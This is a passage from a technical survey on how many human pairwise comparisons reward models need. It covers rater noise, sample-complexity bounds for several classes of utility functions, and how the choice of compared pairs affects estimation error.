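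The rubric study treats its 71.4 per cent agreement between experts as a practical upper limit for any reward model trained on such labels, but this limit is too low. When two people disagree, either may have made a mistake, whereas a perfect model would always choose the answer that most people give. If the experts' answers on each pair are independent draws with the same probabilities, a perfect model could match a single expert up to 82.7 per cent of the time.

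Much of the disagreement between annotators is about whether one answer is better at all. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), annotators compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In 63 per cent of the cases where two annotators disagreed, one called a tie and the other picked an answer. When both picked an answer, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.68. These figures exclude one of the six annotators, who agreed less with the rest, so they somewhat overstate agreement. If annotators were forced to choose, many of these ties would become votes that look like opposite preferences.

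People also sometimes change their answers when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot replies after three days and preferred the same reply in 68.0 per cent of them. The rate was 73.9 per cent when they had first rated that reply much better and 58.6 per cent when they had rated it slightly better. This fits any model in which people's answers are noisier for closer pairs, but with so few repeats the difference could be due to chance.

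A larger study gives similar evidence. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 404 people who chose between hypothetical kidney patients in at least three sessions, with six comparisons repeated throughout. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. Their answers were least stable on pairs that involved many trade-offs and on pairs where the utility function fitted to their own choices gave the two patients similar scores.

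Part of this instability was systematic. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and found that a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some people came to rely on fewer features. Every answer model in this section assumes a fixed utility function, so it would treat such a change as noise and average the old preferences with the new ones.

Inconsistent raters can also give systematically higher or lower scores than consistent ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied scores rather than comparisons. In one dataset, the same person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half gave ratings 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent raters reversed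 the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Some of this may be a ceiling effect, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if careless raters are more lenient, adding more of them would move the average further from the careful raters' view.

A developer can check for some of these problems by asking people a small share of the questions again, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. If people contradict themselves about as often as they contradict one another, most of the disagreement is noise, and more answers will help. If they contradict themselves much less often, they probably want different things, and a single utility function will misrepresent some of them. People who answer consistently can still share a bias or overlook the same hidden flaw. Detecting that requires judging the same pairs more carefully, with more time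 or better tools.

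## Choosing the class of utility functions

A learner can find only utility functions in the class it searches. If the class contains only weighted sums of features and a person cares about combinations of features, more comparisons lead to the best weighted sum, which may still fit the person's preferences poorly. A richer class reduces this risk, but more of its functions agree with any set of answers, so the learner needs more comparisons to choose among them.

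Researchers have proved that a feasible number of comparisons is enough to learn linear utilities, a common family of welfare functions, some utilities over sets of goods, smooth functions of a few features, and separate scores for the items on a short list. Developers mostly use large neural networks, for which the proven numbers are too large to be useful.

### A separate score for each item

The simplest class gives each of N items on a fixed list its own score. It suits a chess league or a public ranking of chatbots.

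Learning theory measures how rich such a class is by the patterns of answers it can produce. A class *shatters* a set of pairs if, for every pattern of answers to them, some function in the class gives that pattern. The size of the largest set it shatters is its *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*. With three items, separate scores shatter the pairs (a, b) and (b, c), because all four patterns can occur. They don't shatter the set once (a, c) is added, because no scores put a above b, b above c and c above a. In general, separate scores shatter a set of pairs whenever the pairs form no closed loop, so the VC dimension for N items is N − 1.

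The earlier bounds for predicting noise-free answers hold for any class if the VC dimension replaces the number of features. For 100 chatbots, an error of 5 per cent and 99 per cent confidence require about 2,100 random comparisons, before constants and logarithmic factors. Getting the whole ranking right takes many more, because the data must include all 99 pairs of neighbours in the true ranking. Swapping two neighbours changes only the answer to the comparison between them, so their order can't be inferred from other comparisons. Random draws from the 4,950 possible pairs take about 26,000 comparisons on average to include all 99.

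*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) cites a procedure for estimating the scores of N answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The procedure needs only on the order of N log³N comparisons for its estimates to be consistent as N grows.

Alon, Moran and Moran (2026), in *Sorting from Counterexamples*, study a different kind of feedback, in which the learner proposes a complete ranking and the user points out one pair in the wrong order. If j of these corrections are false, the learner needs on the order of N log N + Nj rounds to rank N items. Their method represents each ranking as an equal-volume region of an N-dimensional cube. The learner proposes the ranking at the centre of gravity of the remaining volume, and each true correction removes at least 37 per cent of that volume. For 100 items, about 800 true corrections leave only one ranking.

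A learner that predicted each pair separately, without having to output a consistent ranking, would need only N log N + j rounds. Requiring a consistent ranking, which any utility function must produce, therefore makes each false correction add N times as many rounds.

Learning a separate score for each item gives no way to score new items. Chatbot annotators usually see each reply once, and the reward model must then score replies that nobody has compared, so the score has to depend on features of the reply.

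### Linear utilities and curves that become linear

For linear utilities with Bradley-Terry answers, Zhu and colleagues' bound on the squared error in the margins is of order m/n, where m is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. No method can improve on that order in the worst case. A linear utility fits when the value each feature adds doesn't depend on the other features, as was assumed for the six outcomes in the heart transplant study.

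Results for linear utility functions also apply to functions that are nonlinear in the features, as long as utility is linear in the unknown weights. For example, a developer can add the square of each feature and the product of each pair as new features. With 50 original features, this gives 1,325 in total, so reaching the same error takes about 26 times as many comparisons.

Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, use a similar idea to learn how much a person values different amounts of money. They divide the range of amounts into intervals and treat the increase in utility over each interval as an unknown weight. Suppose $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1. A person who prefers a guaranteed $50 to a 60 per cent chance of $100 reveals that $50 has a utility of at least 0.6, so the first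 half of the range accounts for at least 60 per cent of the total increase. The expected utility of any such gamble is linear in the weights, so learning them is a linear problem.

The algorithm chooses the questions and assumes that people answer without error. Each round of questions then shrinks the region that contains the true weights by at least a constant factor. Approximating a general curve by straight segments also introduces error, which the algorithm reduces by adding intervals as it goes.

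### Linear utilities with few relevant features

Someone choosing a phone may look at only the price, the camera and the interface, even though the phone has hundreds of other attributes. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, study linear utilities in which only s of the m weights differ from zero, and the learner doesn't know which ones. They prove that the best possible squared error in the margins falls from order m/n to order

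s log(m/s)/n.

The learner has to find which s of the m features matter and estimate their weights. The first task contributes roughly s log(m/s) to the formula, which is the logarithm of the number of ways to choose s features from m, and the second adds a smaller term. With 2,048 features of which 100 matter, s log(m/s) is about 300, so the learner needs about a seventh as many comparisons as it would without assuming that only some features matter.

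The estimator that attains this rate has to try every set of s features, which is rarely practical. With 100 features and s = 5, there are about 75 million sets. The usual substitute adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and this makes many of the weights exactly zero. Yao and colleagues prove a bound of order s log(m)/n on this estimator's squared error, almost the best possible, if the data satisfy the *restricted eigenvalue* condition. Roughly, the compared options must differ enough in every direction that concentrates on a few features. Without this condition, they prove only the square root of that bound, so halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons instead of twice as many.

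They tested the penalty on reward models built from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta whose last layer receives 2,048 features. The penalty improved accuracy on held-out human comparisons by at least 3 per cent when they trained only the last layer, and by 0.9 per cent when they trained the whole network.

The penalised model gave non-zero weights to about 4.5 per cent of the features with 800 comparisons from one dataset, and to about 7.5 per cent with 3,200. The penalty shrank as the data grew, so these shares don't measure how many features people's preferences depend on. Sparsity also depends on how the features describe the options. If a network spread the quality of a reply's reasoning over 500 of its 2,048 features, a model of someone who cared only about reasoning would still need 500 non-zero weights.

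### Welfare functions

A policy maker's utility may depend on how well each of d people fares. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, assume that these individual utilities u₁, …, u_d are known and that the policy maker combines them by a *power mean*:

M = (w₁u₁ᵖ + … + w_d u_dᵖ)^(1/p).

The weights w add up to 1 and set how much each person counts, while p determines the attitude to inequality. At p = 1 the welfare is the weighted average. As p approaches 0 it becomes a weighted product, and as p approaches minus infinity it becomes the utility of the worst-off person.

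Suppose two people count equally, and one policy gives them utilities of 9 and 1 while another gives both 4. The first policy has higher welfare under the average (5 versus 4) but lower welfare under the product form (3 versus 4). At p = 1/2 both policies have a welfare of 4, so a noise-free comparison between them shows whether p is above or below 1/2.

If the weights are known, p is the only unknown, but the number of comparisons can still depend on d because, with more people, the preferred policy can switch several times as p rises. The comparison depends on the sign of a sum of 2d exponential terms in p, and such a sum changes sign fewer than 2d times. A set of q pairs therefore divides the possible values of p into at most 2dq intervals, and the answers stay the same within each. To shatter the q pairs, the class must produce all 2^q patterns of answers, so 2^q can be at most 2dq, which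 limits q to the order of log d.

Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the VC dimension is below 2(log₂d + 1) when the weights are known and below 8(d log₂d + 1) when they are not. They also give lower bounds of log₂d + 1 for known weights and d − 1 for unknown weights. Their lemma prints these two lower bounds swapped, which would put the lower bound for known weights above the upper bound once d reaches 10.

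For a fixed ε, the required number of comparisons therefore grows in proportion to log d or d log d. If each answer is wrong with probability ρ, that number is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², the same factor that Xu and colleagues found for AI-written labels.

The paper's example is a US charity that decides which organisations should receive donated food. Earlier research had modelled the utilities of 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and recipients. With 18 people, the VC dimension is at most 10 if the weights are known, and between 17 and 608 if they aren't. Pardeshi and colleagues simulated a decision maker with a chosen p and random weights, and their algorithm estimated the weights more accurately with more comparisons and less noise. It recovered p less accurately when p was negative, perhaps because changing p then has little effect on the answers. Nobody at the charity made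 the welfare comparisons, so the experiment tests the algorithm but not whether real decisions follow a power mean.

### Utilities over sets of goods

A shopper comparing two baskets cares about how the goods in each go together. With g goods there are 2^g possible baskets, and a general utility function could give each an unrelated value. *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons* (Balcan, Vitercik and White, 2016) shows how much structure such a function needs for a learner to predict the comparisons.

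A common assumption is that returns diminish, meaning that a good never adds more value to a basket than it would to a smaller basket contained in it. Mathematicians call such functions *submodular*. When adding a good also never lowers a basket's value, Balcan and colleagues can learn these functions using on the order of g/ε³ random baskets, up to logarithmic factors. But the guarantee covers only pairs in which one basket is worth at least √g times as much as the other, where g is the number of goods. With 100 goods, one basket must be worth at least ten times as much as the other, and few real choices involve so large a difference.

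The factor comes from approximating the utility by the square root of a weighted sum of the goods in a basket. For every utility of this kind, some choice of weights keeps the approximation within a factor of √g of the true value. If one basket is worth more than √g times as much as another, the sum with those weights ranks the two correctly. When the values are closer, it may rank them wrongly, so the learner can't simply look for weights that fit all the answers. The learner also can't tell from a comparison whether the two values are far apart.

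Balcan and colleagues solve this with *landmarks*:

1. The learner draws some random baskets and sorts them by asking for comparisons. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, it needs about 300 of these landmarks.
2. It asks where each remaining basket falls among the landmarks.
3. For every two landmarks, it looks for a weighted sum and a threshold that separate all baskets below the lower landmark from all baskets above the upper one. Such a separation must exist if the landmarks are more than a factor of √g apart.
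4. It keeps the successful pairs of landmarks that lie closest together. To compare two new baskets, it finds a kept separation that puts them on opposite sides.

The formula g/ε³ gives the number of baskets. Placing each basket among 300 landmarks takes about nine comparisons. The learner chooses these comparisons, and the person must answer them without error.

No algorithm can remove the separation entirely. For any polynomial number of training baskets, Balcan and colleagues construct a family of utilities on eight times as many baskets, where each basket's value can be high or low independently of the others. Comparisons of the training baskets therefore contain no information about the other baskets. The high values exceed the low ones by a factor of order g^(1/3)/log g, so any efficient learner will sometimes misrank baskets that far apart.

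Stronger assumptions give stronger guarantees. If every good keeps at least half of its stand-alone value however full the basket is, the guarantee covers all pairs that differ by a factor of two. If value comes only from single goods and from interactions within groups of at most r goods, the pairs don't have to differ by any minimum factor, and the paper gives a bound of order g^r/ε² comparisons. These utilities are linear when each good and each group has its own feature, so the prediction bound for linear utilities applies and gives the smaller order g^r/ε. For example, 100 goods and their pairs give 5,050 features, which puts the bound at about 100,000 noise-free comparisons for an error of 5 per cent.

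### Smooth functions

The most comfortable room temperature depends on humidity and on the person, and discomfort grows gradually on either side of it. A developer may know that such a utility is smooth without knowing its formula. *Kernel* methods encode this smoothness with a function that measures how similar any two options are. Each utility in the class is a weighted sum of similarities to reference options, and a limit on the utility's *norm*, a measure of its size, keeps it from varying too sharply. *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses this class to model how an occupant's comfort depends on a controller's settings and the current conditions.

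A kernel utility is a linear utility with infinitely many features, but the limit on the norm makes most of them almost irrelevant. The *information gain*, Γ, takes the place of the number of features. It measures how much T well-chosen comparisons could reveal about the function. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) notes that Γ grows at the same rate as the logarithm of the number of noticeably different functions in the class.

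In *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) prove the best general result so far for finding a good option when the learner chooses the pairs and answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. After T comparisons, the total loss from all the options the learner has tried is at most of order √(ΓT), up to logarithmic factors. Earlier bounds were larger by a factor of at least √Γ, and for less smooth functions they didn't guarantee that the average loss would fall.

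The number of comparisons depends on the kernel. Suppose the learner must return an option that loses to the best one with probability at most 1/2 + ε. For a linear kernel this takes on the order of m/ε² comparisons. For the squared exponential kernel, which describes extremely smooth functions, it takes about 1/ε², multiplied by a power of log(1/ε) that rises with the number of features. For the Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, the order is

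(1/ε)^(2 + m/ν),

where ν measures smoothness. With ν = 2.5 and two features, halving ε takes seven times as many comparisons. With 32 features it takes about 28,000 times as many.

These orders match the known ones for a learner that sees a noisy numerical score for each option, which is surprising because a comparison gives only a yes or a no. The algorithm achieves them by working in rounds. In each round it compares the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain, then drops every option that is unlikely to be the best. The remaining options are close in value, and Bradley-Terry comparisons give the most information about the margin when the options are close. Without this procedure, the bound would include a factor that reaches 22,000 when utilities range from −5 to 5.

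Kayal and colleagues also tested the algorithm on 275 restaurants from the review site Yelp. They described each restaurant by 32 numbers that a language model had computed from its reviews, and used the ratings of 20 users as the true utilities. Their algorithm found good restaurants with less loss than an earlier algorithm. The theoretical guarantee is weak with 32 features, so the result suggests that these users' tastes were simpler than the class of utility functions allows.

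*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) extends kernel rewards to tasks with many steps, in which people compare whole episodes. Small differences in reward at each step can add up to a large difference in total reward, where the answer curve is flat. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, ten steps are enough to bring back the factor of 22,000.

### Neural networks for smooth rewards

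A neural network can approximate any smooth function without a kernel chosen in advance. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the utility that a policy loses when it always picks the option such a network scores highest. They fit the network by maximum likelihood and let its depth grow with the data. If the true reward has m inputs and smoothness ν, reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of

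(1/ε)^((3 − 2c)(2 + m/ν))

comparisons, where c lies between 0 and 1 and measures how clearly people prefer the best option to the alternatives. Its definition resembles the Tsybakov condition, but only comparisons that involve the best option count. When almost every prompt has a clear winner, c is close to 1 and the exponent is the same as for a Matérn kernel. With no assumption about clarity, c is 0 and the exponent is three times as large.

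For ten inputs and ν = 2, halving the loss takes 128 times as many comparisons when preferences are clear and about two million times as many when they may be unclear. For 1,000 inputs and clear preferences, the factor has 152 digits. Kernels have the same exponent, so the network is not the cause. A function constrained only to be smooth can behave differently in every small region of its input space, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

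The table gives the order of the number of comparisons for each class, leaving out logarithms of ε and δ.

| Class | Comparisons | What ε measures | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, N items | N/ε | Share of pairs misranked | No noise |
| Linear, m features | m/ε² | Typical error in the margin | Bradley-Terry answers |
| Linear, s of m features matter | s log(m/s)/ε² | Typical error in the margin | Bradley-Terry answers, search over all sets of s features |
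| Power mean, d people, known weights | log(d)/ε | Share of pairs misranked | No noise, individual utilities known |
| Power mean, unknown weights | d log(d)/ε | Share of pairs misranked | No noise, individual utilities known |
| Submodular, g goods | g/ε³ baskets | Share of far-apart pairs misranked | No noise, values a factor of √g apart |
| Matérn kernel, smoothness ν | (1/ε)^(2 + m/ν) | Chance above one half that the best option wins | Bradley-Terry answers, learner picks the pairs |
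| Neural network, smoothness ν | (1/ε)^((3 − 2c)(2 + m/ν)) | Utility lost by the policy | Known answer model, few options per prompt |

### When a class of yes/no rewards is learnable

Each of these results shows that one class is learnable. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) instead give a test that separates the learnable classes from all the others, for rewards with only two values, acceptable and unacceptable.

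In their setting, a language model produces an acceptable reply to each prompt with probability at least γ. For each training prompt, the model generates a slate of k replies, and the learner sees which are acceptable. For a new prompt, the model generates k more, and the learner has to pick an acceptable one. "Learnable" means the same as before, except that the slate size must be finite as well as the number of training prompts.

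The test uses a variant of shattering, defined on items that each consist of a prompt and two replies to it. A class of reward functions shatters D items if, for each of the 2^D ways to choose one reply per item, it contains a function that accepts all the chosen replies and rejects all the others. The *alignment dimension* is the largest D for which the class shatters some set of D items. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable if and only if its alignment dimension is finite.

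Consider a class of four reward functions on two prompts, each with a reply a and a reply b:

| Function | Prompt 1, reply a | Prompt 1, reply b | Prompt 2, reply a | Prompt 2, reply b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| r₂ | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| r₃ | reject | accept | accept | reject |
| r₄ | accept | accept | reject | accept |

The class shatters prompt 1 alone, because r₁ accepts only reply a to it and r₃ accepts only reply b. To shatter both prompts, the class needs a function for each of the four ways to choose one reply per prompt, and that function must accept only the chosen replies. The function r₁ does this for a on both prompts, r₂ for a on prompt 1 and b on prompt 2, and r₃ for b on prompt 1 and a on prompt 2. The only candidate for b on both prompts is r₄, but it also accepts a on prompt 1. The class therefore doesn't shatter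 both prompts, and its alignment dimension is 1. If r₄ rejected a on prompt 1, the dimension would be 2.

Pairs in which both replies are acceptable don't count toward the alignment dimension, because the learner can pick either, so even a very rich class can be easy to learn. Suppose reply a is acceptable for every prompt, while reply b may or may not be, independently for each of infinitely many prompts. No finite amount of data determines the reward function, and the VC dimension is infinite. But the alignment dimension is 0, and the learner needs no data, because it can pick a whenever a is on the slate and b otherwise.

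Hanneke and colleagues prove that a finite dimension is enough by training a comparator to identify the acceptable reply in a pair that contains exactly one. The comparator is then applied to every pair on a new slate, and the learner returns the reply with the most wins. If B replies on the slate are unacceptable and the comparator makes no mistake on mixed pairs, every acceptable reply wins at least B times. An unacceptable reply can beat only the other B − 1 unacceptable ones, so it can't have the most wins.

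The slate needs about ln(2/ε)/γ replies, and the number of training prompts is of order

(k²/ε)(D + log(1/δ)),

up to logarithmic factors. If half of the model's replies are acceptable and the learner may fail on 5 per cent of prompts, a slate of eight is enough. With D = 10 and 99 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 19,000 prompts.

The converse holds because the learner has to guess. If the dimension is infinite, then for any amount of training data there is a much larger set of shattered items. Suppose a coin toss decides which reply in each item is acceptable. Most test slates then contain only replies from items the learner has never seen, so its pick on those slates is acceptable only half the time.

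The dimension D is easy to bound for some familiar classes. In one such class, a reply is acceptable when a weighted sum of its m features exceeds a threshold. Every acceptable reply then has a higher sum than every unacceptable one, so the comparator only has to learn a halfspace, and D is at most m. For a finite list of R reward functions, D is at most log₂R, because each pattern requires a different function.

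The result is proved only for yes-or-no rewards, marks without errors, and a class that contains the true reward function. These conditions fit tasks where a program checks the answer better than they fit tasks that depend on human taste. The learner also sees a mark for every reply on the slate, whereas a comparison reveals only which of two replies a person prefers. The algorithm in the proof uses one random pair from each training slate, so it could work with two marked replies per prompt. But it discards every pair with equal marks, and a forced choice between two bad replies can't be distinguished from any other comparison. Hanneke and colleagues leave open which classes of graded rewards can be learned from ordinary comparisons.

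One of their examples shows a risk in learning yes/no rewards and then picking a reply that the model accepts. Suppose every prompt has the same numbered list of replies, and all replies up to some cut-off are acceptable, with a different cut-off for each prompt. No learner can predict the cut-off for a new prompt, so any learned yes/no reward is often wrong about the replies near it. Yet picking the lowest-numbered reply on the slate always works if the slate contains an acceptable one. A graded score that falls as the number rises would always lead to this choice, even though the true reward is only yes or no.

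### Why the bounds say little about large reward models

A reward model with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, can represent at most 2 to the power of 16 billion different functions, so the alignment dimension of this class is at most 16 billion. Because that is finite, the class passes the test for yes/no rewards. But for a slate of eight and an error of 5 per cent, the formula gives about 20 trillion training prompts.

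Luo and colleagues' bound on the error from limited data leads to a similar conclusion. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is informative only if the number of comparisons exceeds the number of parameters times the number of layers times the number of possible replies to a prompt. A model with a billion parameters and 16 layers would need 32 billion comparisons, even with only two possible replies. The largest dataset described earlier, behind Skywork-Reward-V2, kept 26 million. With fewer comparisons than required, the bound allows a larger error than that of a model that gives every reply the same score.

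Reward models nevertheless learn from far fewer comparisons than the bounds require. Liu and colleagues outperformed the best earlier open model with about 290,000 curated pairs. The bounds allow for every function the network could represent, including functions that memorise arbitrary answers, and they ignore where training starts. A real reward model starts from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, and a single pass through the comparisons changes it only moderately. Existing theory for neural network classifiers doesn't transfer directly either. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* points out that this theory treats the two replies as if they passed through two unrelated networks, whereas a reward model has to score both with the same one.

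Researchers commonly avoid these numbers by assuming, as described earlier, that the features stay fixed and training adjusts only the last layer, which makes the reward linear in the features. For the 2,048 features of Llama-3.2-1B and a typical error of 0.1 in the margin, m/ε² is about 200,000 comparisons, which a large project can collect.

The assumption that utility is linear in the network's fixed features leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is finding features that contain everything people care about. Suppose two replies differ only in that one cites a court case that doesn't exist, and the network gives both the same features. Every choice of weights then scores them equally, so the last layer can't learn to prefer the reply without the fake case, however many comparisons it is trained on. If the features differ only slightly between the two replies, the right weights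 may have to be very large, which violates the theorems' limits on weights and margins.

Training the whole network can repair such features, but then the count of 2,048 unknowns no longer applies. The number of comparisons a large reward model needs probably depends mostly on how much of the relevant structure its features already contain from pretraining, which cannot be measured using these theorems. A developer can get some indication of this by training one model with fixed features and another with trainable features on the same comparisons. If the second is much more accurate on held-out pairs, the fixed features were missing relevant structure, and the linear formula would have given too low an estimate of the comparisons needed.

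## Choosing a fixed set of pairs

The choice of pairs can greatly affect the quality of a reward model, even when the number of answers, the people giving them, and the class of utility functions searched stay the same. Developers often have to choose every pair before the first answer arrives, for instance when they send one large batch to contractors. They then need pairs that reveal the differences that will matter when the reward model is used.

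### Comparisons as a graph

The pairs chosen from a fixed list of items form a graph, in which each item is a point and a line joins any two items that people compare. With four items of nearly equal utility (A, B, C and D) and a budget of 600 comparisons, one developer might compare only neighbours in a chain (A with B, B with C, C with D), 200 times each. Another might compare all six pairs 100 times each, which makes a *complete graph*.

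If answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, 200 comparisons of two nearly equal items estimate their margin with a variance of 4/200 = 0.02. The first developer never compares A with D and has to add up three neighbouring margins, so the variance for A and D is 0.06. In the complete graph, the 100 direct comparisons of A and D give an estimate with a variance of 0.04. The indirect estimates through B and through C each add two margins, so each has a variance of 0.08. Combining all three estimates reduces the variance to 0.02.

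The table adds a *star*, in which people compare B with each of the other items 200 times. Its last column is explained below.

| Design | Standard error, A and B | A and C | A and D | λ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Star around B | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Chain | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

For neighbours, the chain gives the same variance as the complete graph, but for its two ends the variance is three times as large. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) explain in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that the arithmetic is the same as for electrical circuits. If each comparison is a wire between two items, links in a row add resistance and parallel routes reduce it. When items are nearly equal, the variance of the margin between two of them is proportional to the *effective resistance* between them.

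The chain gets worse as the list grows. For N nearly equal items, it needs (N + 1)/3 times as many comparisons as the complete graph to reach the same total squared error in the scores, which is about 1.7 times as many for four items and 34 times as many for 100. A star needs at most twice as many as the complete graph, however long the list is. A middling item makes a better centre than an outstanding one, because an outstanding item would win almost every comparison, and those results would give little information about how far ahead it is of each other item.

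### How the error depends on the graph

In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) summarise the graph by λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix called the graph's *Laplacian*. λ₂ is the smallest possible average squared difference in score over the compared pairs, when the scores of the N items average zero and their squares add up to 1. It is small when the items fall into groups with few comparisons between them, because scores that differ only between the groups are then equal in almost every compared pair.

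With n comparisons, the total squared error of the maximum-likelihood scores is at most of order

N/(λ₂ n),

and no choice of pairs can improve on order N²/n. The complete graph has the largest possible λ₂, which is 2/(N − 1), and reaches that limit. So do stars and *expanders*, which are graphs with few pairs but no poorly connected groups. For a chain, a ring or a *barbell* (two dense groups joined by a single pair), the error lies between order N³/n and order N⁴/n. A public ranking would look like a barbell if people mostly compared chatbots from the same company.

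Expanders are the practical choice for long lists. A complete graph on 100 items has 4,950 pairs, while an expander that pairs each item with ten others has 500.

Shah and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers compared the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs, or the distances between US cities. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned each of 140 workers to one of five graphs, then repeatedly estimated the scores from five workers' answers. The complete graph gave the smallest errors and the chain the largest, even though the workers may not have answered as the fitted Thurstone model assumes.

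The eigenvalue λ₂ measures only the worst-connected direction, so a bound based on it can overstate how much poor connections increase the error. In the four-item example, the bound is 3.4 times as large for the chain as for the complete graph, while the actual squared error is 1.7 times as large. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) show in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that resistance is a better guide to the error when people compare each pair many times. For two dense groups joined by a long chain, an earlier eigenvalue bound on the relative error grows as N^3.5, while theirs grows as √N. They also prove that no method can get the error much lower than the resistance allows.

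Han and colleagues extend this to graphs in which some items appear far more often than others. Their bound on the error in every margin has one term that depends on the resistance between the two items and another that depends on the weakest connection in the whole graph. Earlier results often required items to appear about equally often, which is unrealistic for a public chatbot ranking, where users want to try the newest one. Extra comparisons of popular items can't increase the resistance between any two items, so they don't weaken this bound.

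Maximum likelihood may not give finite scores even when the graph is connected. If an item loses every comparison, maximum likelihood pushes its score down without limit. Han and colleagues cite the result that the scores are finite if and only if every item has a path to every other item along which each item has beaten the next at least once.

Indirect comparisons also depend on the answer model. In the earlier example where people prefer A to B and B to C by 2 to 1, the Bradley-Terry model implies that 80 per cent would prefer A to C. If the developer assumes only that the preference for A over C is at least as strong as each of the other two, the true figure could be anything from 67 to 100 per cent, and more answers on the same two pairs would not narrow the range. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) makes the general point that under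 such weaker models, some sets of pairs don't determine all the probabilities even with unlimited data.

### Connectivity for any class of utility functions

A graph of individual chatbot replies would consist of isolated pairs, because annotators rarely see a reply twice. The class of utility functions connects them through their shared features. Pukdee and colleagues generalise λ₂ to this case. Take any two functions f and g in the class. Their *connectivity* is the smallest value, over all choices of f and g, of

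(average squared difference between the margins of f and g on the training pairs) / (variance of f − g over the replies to each prompt in the intended use).

If connectivity is close to zero, two utility functions can agree on almost every training pair and still disagree widely where the reward model will be used, so the learner can't determine from the answers which function is right. Computing connectivity requires the pairs but not the answers, so a developer can compute it before paying anyone to compare the pairs.

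When all N items matter equally, connectivity is N times λ₂. In the four-item example, it is 2.67 for the complete graph, 1.33 for the star and 0.78 for the chain.

For linear utilities, connectivity is a smallest eigenvalue, as in the condition for recovering the weights, but rescaled by how much the features vary in use. Suppose the average squared difference in the training pairs is 0.04 for accuracy and 0.0004 for brevity, and the two differences are uncorrelated. The smallest unscaled eigenvalue is then 0.0004. If the variances among replies in use are 0.02 for accuracy and 0.0002 for brevity, dividing by them gives 2 for both features, so the training pairs cover brevity as well as they cover accuracy, and the unscaled eigenvalue is small only because replies hardly differ in brevity.

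Adding functions to a class of utilities can't raise its connectivity, because the larger class contains more pairs of functions that might be hard to tell apart. Pukdee and colleagues therefore suggest computing connectivity for linear utilities as a first check. If it is low, it can't be higher for any class that includes them.

### From connectivity to accuracy

With probability at least 1 − δ, and for any k above zero, the share of pairs in the intended use that the reward model ranks correctly is at least

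(share of pairs with a true margin of k or more) − D·R / (k² × connectivity).

Here D is a constant and R is a complexity term, which grows with the richness of the class and shrinks as the number of comparisons rises. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry answers and a class that contains the true utility function:

1. The reward model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in the margin is smaller than the margin itself.
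2. A pair with a margin of at least k can therefore go wrong only if the error is at least k.
3. By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs with so large an error is at most the mean squared error divided by k².
4. Dividing the error on the training pairs by the connectivity bounds the error in use, up to a constant.

Suppose the true margins are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the mean squared error is 0.0005. The best choice of k is then 0.1, which guarantees 85 per cent accuracy. Halving the connectivity doubles the error bound and lowers the guarantee to 81 per cent. Doubling the true margins instead, with the error unchanged, raises the guarantee to 91 per cent. If the errors followed a bell curve unrelated to the margins, the actual accuracy in the original case would be about 99 per cent, so the guarantee is much too loose for setting a budget.

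It also shrinks slowly. For a fixed class, R typically falls in proportion to 1/√n, while Zhu and colleagues' bound on the squared error for linear utilities falls in proportion to 1/n. But the new bound also covers neural networks and separates the effect of the pairs from that of the margins.

### Testing margins and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues tested both factors on 16 artificial items, using a small neural network as the true utility function and another of the same design as the reward model. To isolate the effect of margins, they kept every ranking the same but spaced the utilities evenly, so that any two replies differed by at least 0.125. This made the reward model substantially more accurate when there were few comparisons, with the largest gains on the pairs that had originally been closest. The gains shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

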